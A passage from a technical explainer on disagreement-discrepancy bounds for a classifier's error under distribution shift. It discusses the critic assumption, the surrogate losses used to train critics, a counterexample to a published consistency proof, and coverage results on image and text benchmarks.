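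### Reasons to believe the assumption

Rosenfeld and Garg's main argument is that nobody chose the true labelling to make ĥ fail. They remark that if the true labelling were the worst case, accuracy on the target would be exactly 0%, and ask when that ever happens. This is a good reason to reject the bound based on total variation as too pessimistic, but it doesn't by itself justify the bound from a linear critic, because the true labelling can be far from the worst of all functions and still be worse for ĥ than every linear one. This happens in the last row of the three-region example, where ĥ was right on half the target.

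The true labels can give a classifier a high error even if no adversary chose them. Suppose a network ĥ learns to recognise an animal species partly by the vegetation behind it, because the two went together in the training forest. In a new forest with different vegetation, ĥ makes many mistakes. If the network's features also encode the animal's shape, a linear critic can use the shape where ĥ used the vegetation, and it will then disagree with ĥ in much the same places as the true labels do. If the features encode only the vegetation, no critic built on them can do that.

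So the argument needs evidence that trained features contain enough information, and Rosenfeld and Garg cite three papers for it:

- Kang and colleagues, in *Decoupling representation and classifier for long-tailed recognition* (2020), studied data in which a few classes supply most of the examples. They trained networks in the ordinary way and then adjusted only the final classifier to treat the classes more evenly, which was enough to compete with more elaborate methods.
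- Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations* (2022), looked at networks that rely on misleading cues such as the background. Refitting the last layer on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label removed much of the problem.
- Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *Domain-adjusted regression* (2022), argued that ordinary training may already learn good enough features for new distributions, and that what goes wrong is mostly the linear layer on top.

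If such a result applies to the shift in question, it limits how badly the ideal form can fail. Suppose a linear classifier g has a source error of 3% and a target error of 7%. Replacing the true labelling with g changes ĥ's measured disagreement by at most 3 points on the source and at most 7 points on the target. The true labelling's discrepancy is therefore at most 10 points above g's, and so at most 10 points above the best critic's. The shortfall may well be smaller or absent, because the best critic is chosen to have a larger discrepancy than g.

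The three papers don't fully support this calculation, however, because it needs one linear function that is accurate on source and target together. Refitting the last layer for new conditions shows only that some linear function does well under those conditions, and that function may do worse on the old data. The experiments also covered only particular kinds of change, such as shifts in class frequencies and misleading backgrounds, so their success doesn't guarantee that features learned at three hospitals suffice at a fifth. Mishra and Liu cited the same finding in 2025 to justify linear critics, but didn't test it separately. The finding makes the assumption plausible for networks that resemble those in the original experiments, but doesn't establish it for deep features in general.

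The preprint of Rosenfeld and Garg's paper states a broader principle about simplicity. If every reasonably simple labelling function that roughly fits the source labels would give the classifier a low target error, then a low true error is more likely than a very complex true labelling. This principle is not in the main text of the published version, but it does express the assumption behind the method.

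Whether a labelling counts as simple depends on the features. In the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 11, source inputs are odd, target inputs are even, and the deployed classifier always answers 0. If the only feature is the size of the number, a linear critic can change its answer at a single threshold. It does best by disputing only the number 0, which covers one of the six target inputs and no source inputs, so the bound is about 17%. But under the labelling that gives every even number the label 1, the true error is 100%. The same labelling becomes linear if a second feature records whether a number is even. A critic can then copy it, and the bound rises to 100%.

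### Why use the logits instead of all the features?

Every linear function of the logits is also a linear function of the features, so moving from features to logits shrinks the critic class, often by a lot. The network that Rosenfeld and Garg used for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, has 512 features and 10 logits.

They justify the smaller class with earlier findings that a trained network's features vary mainly along a few directions, often not many more than there are classes. If so, the logits should retain most of the features' information about the source and target, and giving critics access to the rest would make the bounds needlessly pessimistic. Their results fit this argument. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the average gap between the bound and the true accuracy was 28 points with feature critics and 15 with logit critics, while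 coverage fell only from 100% to 98.9%. Mishra and Liu got nearly the same figures when they repeated the comparison.

Reducing the number of feature dimensions is not enough by itself to keep the bounds valid. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions along which the features vary most, and kept fewer and fewer of them. The bounds became lower, but past a certain point a large fraction of them were false.

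A logit critic has access only to ĥ's scores, so it must give the same answer to any two patches with the same scores, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose ĥ is confidently wrong on many of the fifth hospital's patches and gives them the same scores as patches from the old hospitals that it classifies correctly. A logit critic can't disagree with ĥ on the new patches without also disagreeing on the old ones, so it gains little or nothing. A feature critic could still separate them if their features differ.

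The total variation result applies here too. The discrepancy of a critic that is any function of the logits cannot exceed the total variation distance between the source and target distributions of those logits. For a feature critic, the limit is the same distance between the feature distributions. Any training method that makes the source and target features look alike lowers this limit without necessarily lowering the true error. This is why Rosenfeld and Garg expected the assumption to be less reliable for domain-adversarial training.

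### Does the assumption presuppose the conclusion?

The trained form of the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from the sampling margin, so a sceptic can reasonably object that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The objection is logically correct, because the proof adds only an identity and an allowance for chance to the assumption.

A less circular assumption would be that the true labelling is a linear function of the features. This does not refer to ĥ's error, and it implies the ideal form. But it is much stronger than necessary and probably false for most networks, because a single target input that no accurate linear function labels correctly would refute it. Rosenfeld and Garg instead chose the weakest condition that gives this particular bound. Because that condition assumes so little, it is hardly distinguishable from the result.

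They reply that some assumption is unavoidable, so users need one they can reason about. It is hard to predict which shifts will break a network's calibration, for example, but with the critic assumption users can consider whether some simple function could hurt the classifier at least as much as the truth does. Considering that question led them to the warning about domain-adversarial training, which they derived from how those methods work and then confirmed in experiments. The equivalent statement, "the bound is true", would not have suggested where to look. The equivalence is also useful, because anyone with target labels can use it to test the assumption.

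This reply seems right but incomplete. The evidence for the assumption concerns features and labellings, and it supports the ideal form without referring to ĥ's target error, so the whole argument isn't circular even if its last step is close to a restatement. But such foresight works mainly on one side of the inequality. A user can often tell that a training method will keep every critic's discrepancy low, but without target labels has no comparable way to tell that the true labelling's discrepancy is unusually high, as it would be if the network had never learned the features that matter in the new place.

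The reply also fits the ideal form better than the trained form, which the theorem relies on. The trained form also assumes that minimising a smooth loss from a few dozen starting points finds a critic nearly as damaging as the best one in the class. Knowing about tumours, stains and scanners doesn't help anyone judge whether that is true. Marchant and colleagues prove that, with more than two label classes, minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can select the wrong critic even with unlimited data.

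## Does training find the most damaging critic?

The bound uses whichever critic training returns. If training misses the most damaging critic in the class, the measured discrepancy is too small and the bound is too low. This failure is harder to notice than a badly trained classifier, which usually has a poor test score, because a low bound suggests that the deployed classifier is accurate.

On Entity13, a BREEDS shift with 13 broad classes, Marchant and colleagues used three different loss functions to train critics against the same classifier. The critics reached discrepancies of 9, 19 and 23 points, which gave error bounds of 34.7%, 44.2% and 48.4%. The classifier's actual target error was 46.5%, so only the highest bound held, but nobody could have known which of the three to trust without target labels.

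The loss function matters because training can't optimise the count of disagreements directly. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces some quantity. Most small steps don't change the count, and occasionally one makes it jump, so the count can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function of the critic's scores that is meant to be low when the count is favourable.

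### Four losses that reward disagreement

For a single input, let y be the deployed classifier's answer, right or wrong. Let K be the number of classes, s_c the critic's logit for class c, and p_c the softmax probability computed from it. On source inputs, all four methods below minimise cross-entropy, −log p_y, or the same formula with the true source label in place of y. Cross-entropy is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

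Disagreement is harder to reward, because with more than two classes there are many ways to disagree. The four losses for target inputs are:

- log p_y, which is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka used it in *Estimating generalization under distribution shifts via domain-invariant representations* (2020).
- −log(1 − p_y), which follows from a method called D-BAT that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced for training sets of diverse models.
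- The average of −log p_c over the K − 1 classes other than y. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan used it in *A learning based hypothesis test for harmful covariate shift* (2023).
- log(1 + exp(s_y − s̄)), where s̄ is the average logit of the other K − 1 classes. This is the *disagreement logistic loss* of Rosenfeld and Garg.

For two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues define the D-BAT loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that answers drawn at random from the two models' softmax outputs differ. If one model gives tumour a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the answers differ with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the loss is 0.42. With more classes, one version of the method groups all classes except the first model's answer into one. An error bound uses only the deployed classifier's answer, so that answer gets probability 1 and the loss reduces to −log(1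 − p_y), where p_y is the critic's probability for the same answer.

They, however, wanted a second model that was accurate for different reasons from the first. On the tumour data, a disagreement weight of one millionth gave the best results, raising accuracy at the fifth hospital from 80.3% to 93.1%. They warn that too much weight on disagreement can make the second model give wrong answers. An error bound needs a critic whose answers would be damaging if they were true, so Rosenfeld and Garg weight the two terms equally.

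The table gives each loss for three possible outputs of a critic with ten classes. In the first, the critic agrees confidently, with probability 0.9 on y and the rest spread evenly. In the second, it agrees hesitantly, with 0.2 on y and about 0.09 on each other class. In the third, it disagrees confidently, with 0.9 on one other class and about 0.01 on each of the remaining nine, including y.

| Loss on target inputs | Confident agreement | Hesitant agreement | Confident disagreement |
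|---|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | −0.11 | −1.61 | −4.50 |
| D-BAT | 2.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ginsberg | 4.50 | 2.42 | 4.01 |
| Disagreement logistic | 4.41 | 1.18 | 0.48 |

Negative cross-entropy puts the three outputs in the right order, but it has no lower limit. Suppose there are 100 target inputs. A critic that gives y a probability of e^(−1000) on one input and confidently agrees on the other 99 has an average loss of about −10. A critic that disagrees on all 100, giving y a probability of 0.01 each time, averages about −4.6. Minimising this loss can therefore favour a critic that disagrees with extreme confidence on a few inputs over one that disagrees on many.

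Ginsberg's loss is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over the classes the classifier did not predict. A critic that confidently picks one of those classes leaves tiny probabilities on the rest, and the loss penalises each of them. Hesitant agreement with the classifier therefore scores better than confident disagreement, although only disagreement adds to the discrepancy.

Rosenfeld and Garg designed their loss to be convex in the logits, so training a linear critic can't get stuck in a local minimum of the combined loss. They also designed it to be at least 1, after division by log 2, whenever the critic agrees, so a low average guarantees that agreement is rare. The D-BAT loss has neither property. For example, it is only 0.11 when ten classes are tied at a probability of 0.1. Rosenfeld and Garg describe the earlier losses collectively as non-convex, but Marchant and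 colleagues note that Ginsberg's is convex.

In their comparison, Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics with three of the losses, using the same settings and random seeds:

| Loss | Mean discrepancy on training data | Mean discrepancy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.356 | 0.169 |
| D-BAT | 0.815 | 0.322 |
| Disagreement logistic | 0.833 | 0.332 |

Switching from the disagreement logistic loss to negative cross-entropy would have lowered the average bound by 16 points without making any classifier more accurate. Switching to the D-BAT loss would have lowered it by only one point. That difference was still statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.009), but the D-BAT loss reached very high discrepancies on some shifts. The paper's main text reports that Ginsberg's loss also did worse, but the appendix with the results does not include that loss.

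### A test with unlimited data

A comparison like this ranks the losses but doesn't show whether the best one comes close to the largest possible discrepancy, which nobody can calculate. Marchant and colleagues therefore study the theoretical case where the data are unlimited and the critic may be any function. In that case, a surrogate loss is *Bayes consistent* if, for every pair of source and target distributions, any sequence of critics whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has a discrepancy that approaches its maximum.

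An unrestricted critic can choose its scores at each input separately, so it is enough to study one input. Let r be the source density there divided by the target density. As in the three-region example, the best critic disagrees with the deployed classifier if r is below 1 and agrees if r is above 1. A surrogate passes the test if minimising

r × (agreement loss) + (disagreement loss)

leads to the same answer at every r.

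Take ten classes and r = 0.8. The target density is higher, so the best critic disagrees. With the disagreement logistic loss, the combined loss is convex and treats the nine classes other than y alike, so their logits are equal at the minimum. Only one number is left to find, the lead u of y's logit over each of the others. The quantity to minimise is

0.8 × log(1 + 9e^(−u)) + log(1 + e^u).

At u = 0 all ten classes tie. Raising u slightly reduces the first term at a rate of 0.8 × 9/10 = 0.72 and increases the second at a rate of 0.5, so the total initially falls and its minimum is at a positive u. Solving exactly gives u ≈ 0.66, where y has a probability of 0.18 and each other class has 0.09, so the critic wrongly agrees.

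The same happens whenever 0.9r exceeds 0.5, so the critic wrongly agrees at every ratio between 10/18 (about 0.56) and 1. For K classes the lower end is K/(2K − 2), which is 0.75 for three classes and approaches 0.5 as K grows. With two classes it is 1, so the problem disappears. This happens because cross-entropy is high at a ten-way tie, where y has only a tenth of the probability, and a small lead for y reduces it quickly. The disagreement loss compares y only with the average of the other classes and rises more slowly.

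Ginsberg's loss does worse on this test. At its minimum, the critic gives y a probability of r/(1 + r) and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. With ten classes and r = 0.8, y gets 0.44 and each other class gets 0.06. The critic wrongly agrees whenever r is between 1/(K − 1) and 1, or between 0.11 and 1 for ten classes.

Together, these mistakes can make training miss the discrepancy entirely. In one example, the inputs fall into two regions. Region A contains 40% of the source and 50% of the target, so r is 0.8 throughout. Region B contains 60% of the source and 50% of the target, so r is 1.2 throughout. The best critic disagrees throughout A and agrees throughout B, for a discrepancy of 10 points. Minimising either loss gives a critic that agrees everywhere, for a discrepancy of zero. If the deployed classifier were wrong on all of A and right on all of B, its target error would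 be 50%, but the bound would be only 40% plus a sampling margin that shrinks to zero as the data grow.

Marchant and colleagues prove the general result for both losses, and the calculation above confirms it. Their theorem also gives a minimum shortfall that doesn't depend on the affected region's share of the data. This minimum can't be right as stated, because a region with 1% of the target inputs can't change the discrepancy by more than 1 percentage point. The proof appears to leave out a factor for the region's share. The shortfall is still positive with this factor restored, so the conclusion that the losses are inconsistent still holds.

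The weight on the disagreement term affects where the critic switches its answer. Rosenfeld and Garg originally divided cross-entropy by log K and the disagreement loss by log 2. With ten classes, those constants would move the switch from 0.56 to about 1.85, so the critic would disagree at some inputs where it should agree. They dropped the constants because this often raised the discrepancy. By the same calculation, multiplying the disagreement term by 2(K − 1)/K, or 1.8 for ten classes, would put the switch at 1. Neither paper reports results with that weight.

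### The proposed replacement

Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − p_y) as the disagreement loss, to mirror the −log p_y used for agreement. This is the D-BAT loss with the deployed classifier's answer treated as certain. Rosenfeld and Garg had tested it in that form two years earlier, though Marchant and colleagues present it as new. Their new result is a theorem that this loss, combined with cross-entropy, is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

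The theorem fails at the input used above. With r = 0.8, the quantity to minimise is

−0.8 × log p_y − log(1 − p_y).

The loss depends only on p_y and is lowest when p_y = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The remaining 0.56 can be split among the other nine classes in any way without changing the loss. If one class receives all of it, that class has the largest probability and the critic disagrees. If the nine classes share it equally, each gets about 0.06 and the critic agrees. Both critics minimise the loss, so minimising it does not guarantee the disagreement it is meant to produce.

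In the example with regions A and B, a critic that spreads the remainder evenly agrees everywhere. (In B, p_y is 0.55, so agreement is both forced and correct.) This critic has the lowest possible surrogate loss but zero discrepancy, even though the largest possible discrepancy is 10 points. Bayes consistency rules out a critic that minimizes the surrogate loss without maximizing the discrepancy.

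The error in the proof is in Lemma 19, at the step that should show that a critic with the wrong answer always has a surrogate loss clearly above the minimum. When r is below 1, the wrong answer is agreement, which means that y has the largest probability. Marchant and colleagues replace that condition with p_y > 1/2, which is equivalent only when there are two classes. With ten classes, y can have the largest probability at 0.44 or even 0.11, so the proof leaves out the critics that break the theorem. They make the same mistake in an earlier appendix, where they say that the remaining probability may be distributed arbitrarily and then conclude that the critic disagrees.

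Results for ordinary classification gave reason for caution. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (2017) cites earlier work by Tewari and Bartlett showing that consistency for two classes does not guarantee consistency for more. It then uses a condition that requires the loss to have a unique minimiser at each input, one that ranks the right class highest. The D-BAT loss fails this condition when r is between 1/(K − 1) and 1, because it has a family of minimisers, some of which rank the wrong class highest.

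Marchant and colleagues released the paper in December 2025, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it as a poster for 2026. Acceptance doesn't affect the counterexample, which anyone can check with a calculator. The table shows what remains true for ten classes.

| Disagreement loss | Probability of y at r = 0.8 | Each other class at r = 0.8 | Ratios below 1 where a minimiser agrees |
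|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement logistic | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.56 to 1, always |
| Ginsberg | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.11 to 1, always |
| D-BAT | 0.44 | any split of 0.56 | 0.11 to 1, for some splits |

With two classes, all three losses are equivalent and consistent. With more classes, none of them is consistent, but at least some minimisers of the D-BAT loss are right at every ratio r. A minimiser disagrees if its leading alternative holds more than a fraction r of the probability not given to y.

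The critic's starting probabilities may decide which minimiser training reaches. When p_y is too high, a step of gradient descent on the combined D-BAT loss raises the logit of every other class in proportion to that class's current probability, so the runner-up gains most. Suppose a critic starts with 0.90 on y, 0.09 on a runner-up and 0.01 spread over the remaining eight classes. If its ten logits could move freely at r = 0.8, small steps of gradient descent would end with about 0.54 on the runner-up and 0.44 on y, and the critic would disagree. If the nine other classes started equal, they would stay equal and the critic would agree. With the disagreement logistic loss, both starts lead to the same wrong answer. Real critics are linear functions whose logits at different inputs are tied together, so this is only a plausible reason why the D-BAT loss might do well in practice.

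Even a correct consistency theorem would have little bearing on a linear critic, because it would concern unrestricted critics, whose bounds are usually vacuous for images. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call Bayes consistency a first step. They set aside a stronger property, which compares the trained model with the best one in a particular class, because existing results mostly cover simple classes such as linear models, not deep networks. This reason is weaker for error bounds, since the deployed network stays fixed and the critic on top of it is linear.

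### Which loss reaches the highest discrepancy?

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Marchant and colleagues reran the 2023 study with its published code, covering 11 image datasets and 130 combinations of a shift and a trained model. In almost 80% of the combinations, the D-BAT loss found a more damaging critic, meaning one with a higher discrepancy, than the older disagreement logistic loss did. A paired test gave a p-value of about 2 × 10^(−11). These results only compare trained critics with each other, so both losses may have fallen far short of the true maximum discrepancy.

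They also trained their own classifiers on nine datasets and compared all three losses in the table above, choosing the best of 30 critics each time. On unaltered target data, the D-BAT loss gave the highest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases, and its lead grew when they altered images to make the bound fail. The next table gives some of the bounds for unaltered targets.

| Target | Actual error | Bound, Ginsberg | Bound, disagreement logistic | Bound, D-BAT |
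|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with added frost | 16.9% | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 images with changed contrast | 33.0% | 48.1% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Satellite images from later years | 47.1% | 55.3% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Living17, new kinds of animal | 69.5% | 61.8% | 84.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, photographs of objects | 24.6% | 47.4% | 97.4% | 100% |

Marchant and colleagues caution against reading much into single rows, because they computed each bound only once and several steps involve chance. But the differences between the columns are large. In the first row, switching from the disagreement logistic loss to the D-BAT loss raises the bound by 30 points, although the smaller bound already held. The D-BAT loss gave a bound of 100% for seven of the unaltered targets, compared with three for the disagreement logistic loss and none for Ginsberg's.

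A higher discrepancy is better evidence that training has searched the critic class well, and it protects against false bounds, but it doesn't make the bound more informative. The critic assumption only requires a critic at least as damaging as the truth, and any discrepancy beyond that loosens the bound. If the most damaging linear critic gives a bound of 100%, a lower bound from the same class is partly due to incomplete optimisation. The lower bound may well hold, but it relies on training having stopped at a critic that is still at least as damaging as the truth, which is harder to reason about than the richness of a critic class.

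The 2023 and 2025 results also conflict. Rosenfeld and Garg found the D-BAT loss slightly worse on average, but in the 2025 rerun the same formula did better most of the time. Numerical precision may be part of the reason. If a computer rounds p_y to exactly 1, −log(1 − p_y) becomes infinite. Marchant and colleagues avoided this by computing with logarithms throughout. The two teams may also have used different critics, since Rosenfeld and Garg don't specify whether the critics in their comparison were functions of the features or of the logits. Neither paper resolves the conflict, so the ranking of these two losses is less certain than the p-values suggest.

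### Detecting a harmful shift

Ginsberg and colleagues designed their loss for a statistical test of whether a shift is likely to harm a classifier, not for bounding the error. The test trains a critic to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the classifier on a small batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the critic disagrees much more often than one trained on a fresh batch from the source would.

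Marchant and colleagues repeated this test on a public set of heart disease records, using the original five levels of severity. Earlier work had used two classes, disease or no disease, for which the losses are equivalent. They trained critics made of decision trees and repeated each experiment 500 times. They measured performance by the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted batch scores as more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen unshifted one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

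| New records in each batch | Ginsberg loss | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap at any batch size. The improvement matters most for batches of ten records, where the older loss puts a shifted and an unshifted batch in the wrong order about 18% of the time and the newer one about 9%. The result comes from one small dataset and doesn't include a comparison with the disagreement logistic loss.

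Marchant and colleagues credit the improvement to consistency, but with five classes the D-BAT loss isn't consistent either. Ginsberg's method also gives disagreement a weight of only about 1/n, where n is the number of source examples. If the rerun kept that weight, the two losses' minimisers could differ only where the target density was more than n times the source density. A more likely explanation is that Ginsberg's loss penalises a critic for settling on one alternative diagnosis, which is a natural way for decision trees to disagree.

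Anyone calculating an error bound can train critics with all of the losses and keep the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy, instead of choosing one loss. The earlier argument about choosing among 30 critics still applies, because it doesn't depend on how each critic was trained. On Entity13, this method would have selected the only one of the three bounds that was true. On the CIFAR-10 images with added frost, it would have selected a bound of 56.7% for a classifier that was wrong 16.9% of the time.

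## How often has the bound held on natural shifts?

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, which provide 32 shifts with labelled targets.

| Dataset | Source | Targets | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in 10 classes | Newly collected photographs; images with frost, pixelation or altered saturation | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | Images with fog, motion blur, altered contrast or spatter | 4 |
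| FMoW | Satellite images from 2002–13 | Images from 2013–16 and from 2016–18 | 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour patches from three hospitals | Patches from a fourth and a fifth hospital | 2 |
| BREEDS (four datasets) | Some kinds of object from each broad class | Other kinds of object, newly collected images, or both | 12 |
| OfficeHome | Product pictures of everyday objects | Art, clip art and ordinary photographs | 3 |
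| DomainNet | Photographs | Paintings, sketches and clip art | 3 |
| VisDA | Computer-rendered objects | Two sets of real images | 2 |

Seven of these shifts are artificial, because software added the frost, fog and other corruptions to existing CIFAR images. The other 25 come from differences in how people made or collected the images.

The networks were ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, standard image classifiers published in 2016 and 2017. Most were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those for Camelyon17 and BREEDS were trained from scratch, in the case of BREEDS because its pictures come from ImageNet.

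Rosenfeld and Garg trained the networks in five ways. Ordinary training uses only labelled source images. FixMatch also trains the network on its own confident predictions for unlabelled target images, and BN-adapt recalculates some of the network's internal averages on target images. The other two, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial methods, which train the network to make source and target features hard to tell apart. As expected, the bound failed more often with these two methods, and the results below exclude them unless stated otherwise.

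The published percentages fit a total of 90 cases (30 shifts with three training methods each), whereas all 32 shifts would give 96. Mishra and Liu list 30 shifts in the data that Rosenfeld and Garg released, and the two hospital shifts are not among them. The averages therefore probably leave out the tumour data, the only medical images in the collection.

### The 2023 results

The table compares the bound (at δ = 1%) with the four softmax-based estimators. The third column is the average distance between the predicted and actual error, in percentage points. The last column is the average shortfall when the prediction was too low.

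| Method | Coverage | Average distance | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.5% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Bound, feature critics | 100% | 28.1 | none |
| Bound, logit critics | 98.9% | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Bound, logit critics, no sampling margin | 75.6% | 8.9 | 7.7 |

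With logit critics, the bound held in 89 of the 90 cases, and in the remaining case the error exceeded it by a tenth of a percentage point. It held even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70 percentage points. Feature critics give looser bounds. With them, a typical bound would be about 48% for a classifier with an error of 20%.

An estimator equally likely to be too high or too low would cover about half the cases. All four estimators cover far fewer, so they are systematically optimistic. Their predictions were also further from the truth when accuracy was lower, which is when errors in the estimate matter most.

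One violation in 90 cases is a good result, but it doesn't establish a violation rate of 1%. Even if the cases were independent, the long-run rate could be as high as about 5%. They aren't independent, because three networks share each target and several shifts share each source, so the evidence is closer to that of 30 separate tests, or perhaps ten.

### Could the estimators be made equally safe?

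The comparison is a little unfair to the estimators, which aim to be close and not to be safe. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore tried to make them conservative. They set aside one dataset and used the labelled targets of all the others to find a correction that would reach a chosen coverage. The correction either added a constant to every predicted error or rescaled the predictions. They then applied it to the dataset they had set aside, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. Adding a constant generally worked better for the two strongest estimators:

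| Method | Coverage aimed for | Coverage reached | Average distance | Average shortfall when too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence plus constant | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| Thresholded confidence plus constant | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 | 12.7 |
| Optimal transport plus constant | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Optimal transport plus constant | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 | 4.8 |
| Bound, logit critics | 99% | 98.9% | 15.0 | 0.1 |

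Rosenfeld and Garg conclude that the corrected estimators are less accurate than the bound. This is clearly true at 99%, but at 95% optimal transport was slightly closer to the actual error. It also had five violations in 90, all large, while the bound had one. Based on these figures, someone who can tolerate an occasional miss of 6 or 7 points has little reason to prefer the bound.

The correction requires a collection of past shifts with target labels, and it requires the next shift to resemble them. The bound requires neither, and a user who wants more protection can lower δ. Setting δ to 0.1% covered all 90 cases and raised the average distance only from 15.0 to 17.4 points.

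### What the sampling margin contributes

The sampling margin accounts for about two-thirds of the bound's looseness. Without it, the predictions missed the actual error by 8.9 points on average, and 22 of the 90 were too low, by an average of 7.7 points. Counting those 22 misses as negative, the predictions averaged about 5 points above the actual error. With the margin, they averaged about 15 points above, so the margin must have averaged about 10 points.

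The margin also accounts for much of the coverage, since it turned 21 of the 22 misses into true bounds. In each miss without the margin, the true labelling had a larger discrepancy with the classifier than the critic had on the samples used. The critic assumption is about the underlying distributions, so these results leave open how many of the 22 misses are real failures of the assumption and how many are sampling noise.

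Some misses would occur even if the assumption were always true. If every critic were exactly as damaging as the true labelling, chance would make about half the predictions too low. So the number of misses is unremarkable, and their size is more informative.

With 1,000 held-out samples on each side, the margin would be 10.7 points, close to the average. If the classifier's error and the critic's disagreement are both around 30% on the target and much lower on the source, noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. Misses due to chance would then average about 2 points. The average miss of 7.7 points is far more than noise should produce at that sample size.

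Small samples could produce larger misses, and they seem to have done so. Rosenfeld and Garg also applied the added constant to the bound without its margin. Judging by how much it raised the average, the constant had to be about 15 points to reach 99% coverage on the other datasets, so at least one miss must have been about that large. The ordinary margin, which depends on sample size, covered every miss to within a tenth of a point. A margin of 15 points arises only with small samples, such as 800 source examples and 200 target inputs, so the largest miss came from a case where noise of several points is normal.

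Small samples probably don't explain all the misses, though. Only about 20 of the 90 shifts, a little over 20%, had fewer than 500 target samples. If half of those missed by chance, about 12 misses would remain among the larger samples, where chance misses should be small. Choosing the critic with the largest measured discrepancy also raises the predictions, which makes chance misses rarer.

Most likely, the trained form of the critic assumption failed by a few points on some of these shifts, and the margin hid the failures. This is an inference from averages. The published tables don't list the individual misses with their sample sizes, so we can't tell from them which shifts were affected.

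With much larger samples, the margin would be too small to conceal such failures, so coverage could be lower than 98.9%.

### The 2025 reruns

Mishra and Liu repeated the test using the features Rosenfeld and Garg had released, so the deployed networks were the same and only the critics were new. Coverage with logit critics was again 98.9%, but the one violation was 1.7 points instead of 0.1. Without the margin, coverage fell to 68.1%, compared with 75.6% in the original test.

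Their percentages fit 91 cases, probably the original 90 and one test on text. Without the margin, the bound failed in 29 of them, by an average of 7.8 points. The average prediction was still about 5 points above the actual error, so the new critics were about as damaging overall as the original ones. But in at least six of the original cases, the bound went from holding to failing when someone else trained the critics. The classifier and images were the same, so the critic assumption was close enough to its limit in those cases that details of the critics' training decided whether the bound held. This change doesn't show up in the coverage with the margin, which was identical.

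Marchant and colleagues also checked how often the bound held when they reran 130 combinations of a shift and a network, and their results at first seem to conflict with the original ones. Both teams plotted the share of violated bounds against δ. If the theorem's conditions hold, that share should exceed δ only by chance. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it stayed at or below δ for values of δ up to 20%. Marchant and colleagues found that it exceeded δ when δ was small, both with the original disagreement logistic loss and with their proposed replacement.

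The two plots may not cover the same models. The 2023 plot leaves out domain-adversarial networks. Marchant and colleagues included them in their experiments but don't state whether their plot includes them. For these networks alone, they count 13 violations with the original loss and 6 with their own, which is 10% and 4.6% of all 130 combinations. If their plot pools all the models, and if the counts refer to δ = 1% as in 2023, it would show excess violations even if the bound never failed for any other network.

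Mishra and Liu's version of the plot supports this explanation. It covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, and they report an excess only for their modified bound, not for the original. So there is no clear evidence that the 2023 finding failed to replicate for these networks. The plots are also too coarse to show much about small values of δ, because a single violation in 90 cases is already a rate of 1.1%.

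### Newly trained networks

Reusing the released features tests the critics but not the choice of networks. For their experiments with altered images, Marchant and colleagues did not have the exact 2023 networks and data splits, so they trained their own networks in the ordinary way. They also added iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which the target images come from cameras at other locations. Before altering any images, they applied the bound to 17 targets with the original loss and logit critics.

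The bound held on all 17, but it was much looser than in 2023. On average it was 32 points above the actual error, compared with 15 before, and three of the bounds were a vacuous 100%. The looseness was concentrated in three datasets:

| Targets | Number | Average actual error | Average bound | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, OfficeHome and iWildCam | 7 | 36.7% | 95.6% | 58.9 points |
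| All others | 10 | 40.1% | 54.0% | 14.0 points |

The three datasets have 100, 65 and 182 classes. A logit critic has one input per class, so it has more freedom when there are many classes. This may partly explain the size of the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. CIFAR-100 and OfficeHome supplied 21 of the 90 cases in 2023, and gaps this large in all 21 would have accounted for nearly all of the 15-point average. However, the 2023 average included networks trained with FixMatch and BN-adapt, and Marchant and colleagues calculated each of their bounds only once.

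The bound therefore kept its high coverage on new networks but not its tightness. This is a real limitation for a hospital considering the method, because the 15-point average from 2023 may be a poor guide to how useful the bound will be for its own classifier.

### Beyond image classifiers

Mishra and Liu's text test used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. The target was the comments labeled as mentioning Black people, and the source was the rest. They balanced the two classes, which left about 9,000 validation comments on each side. The classifier was a linear model on top of BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers.

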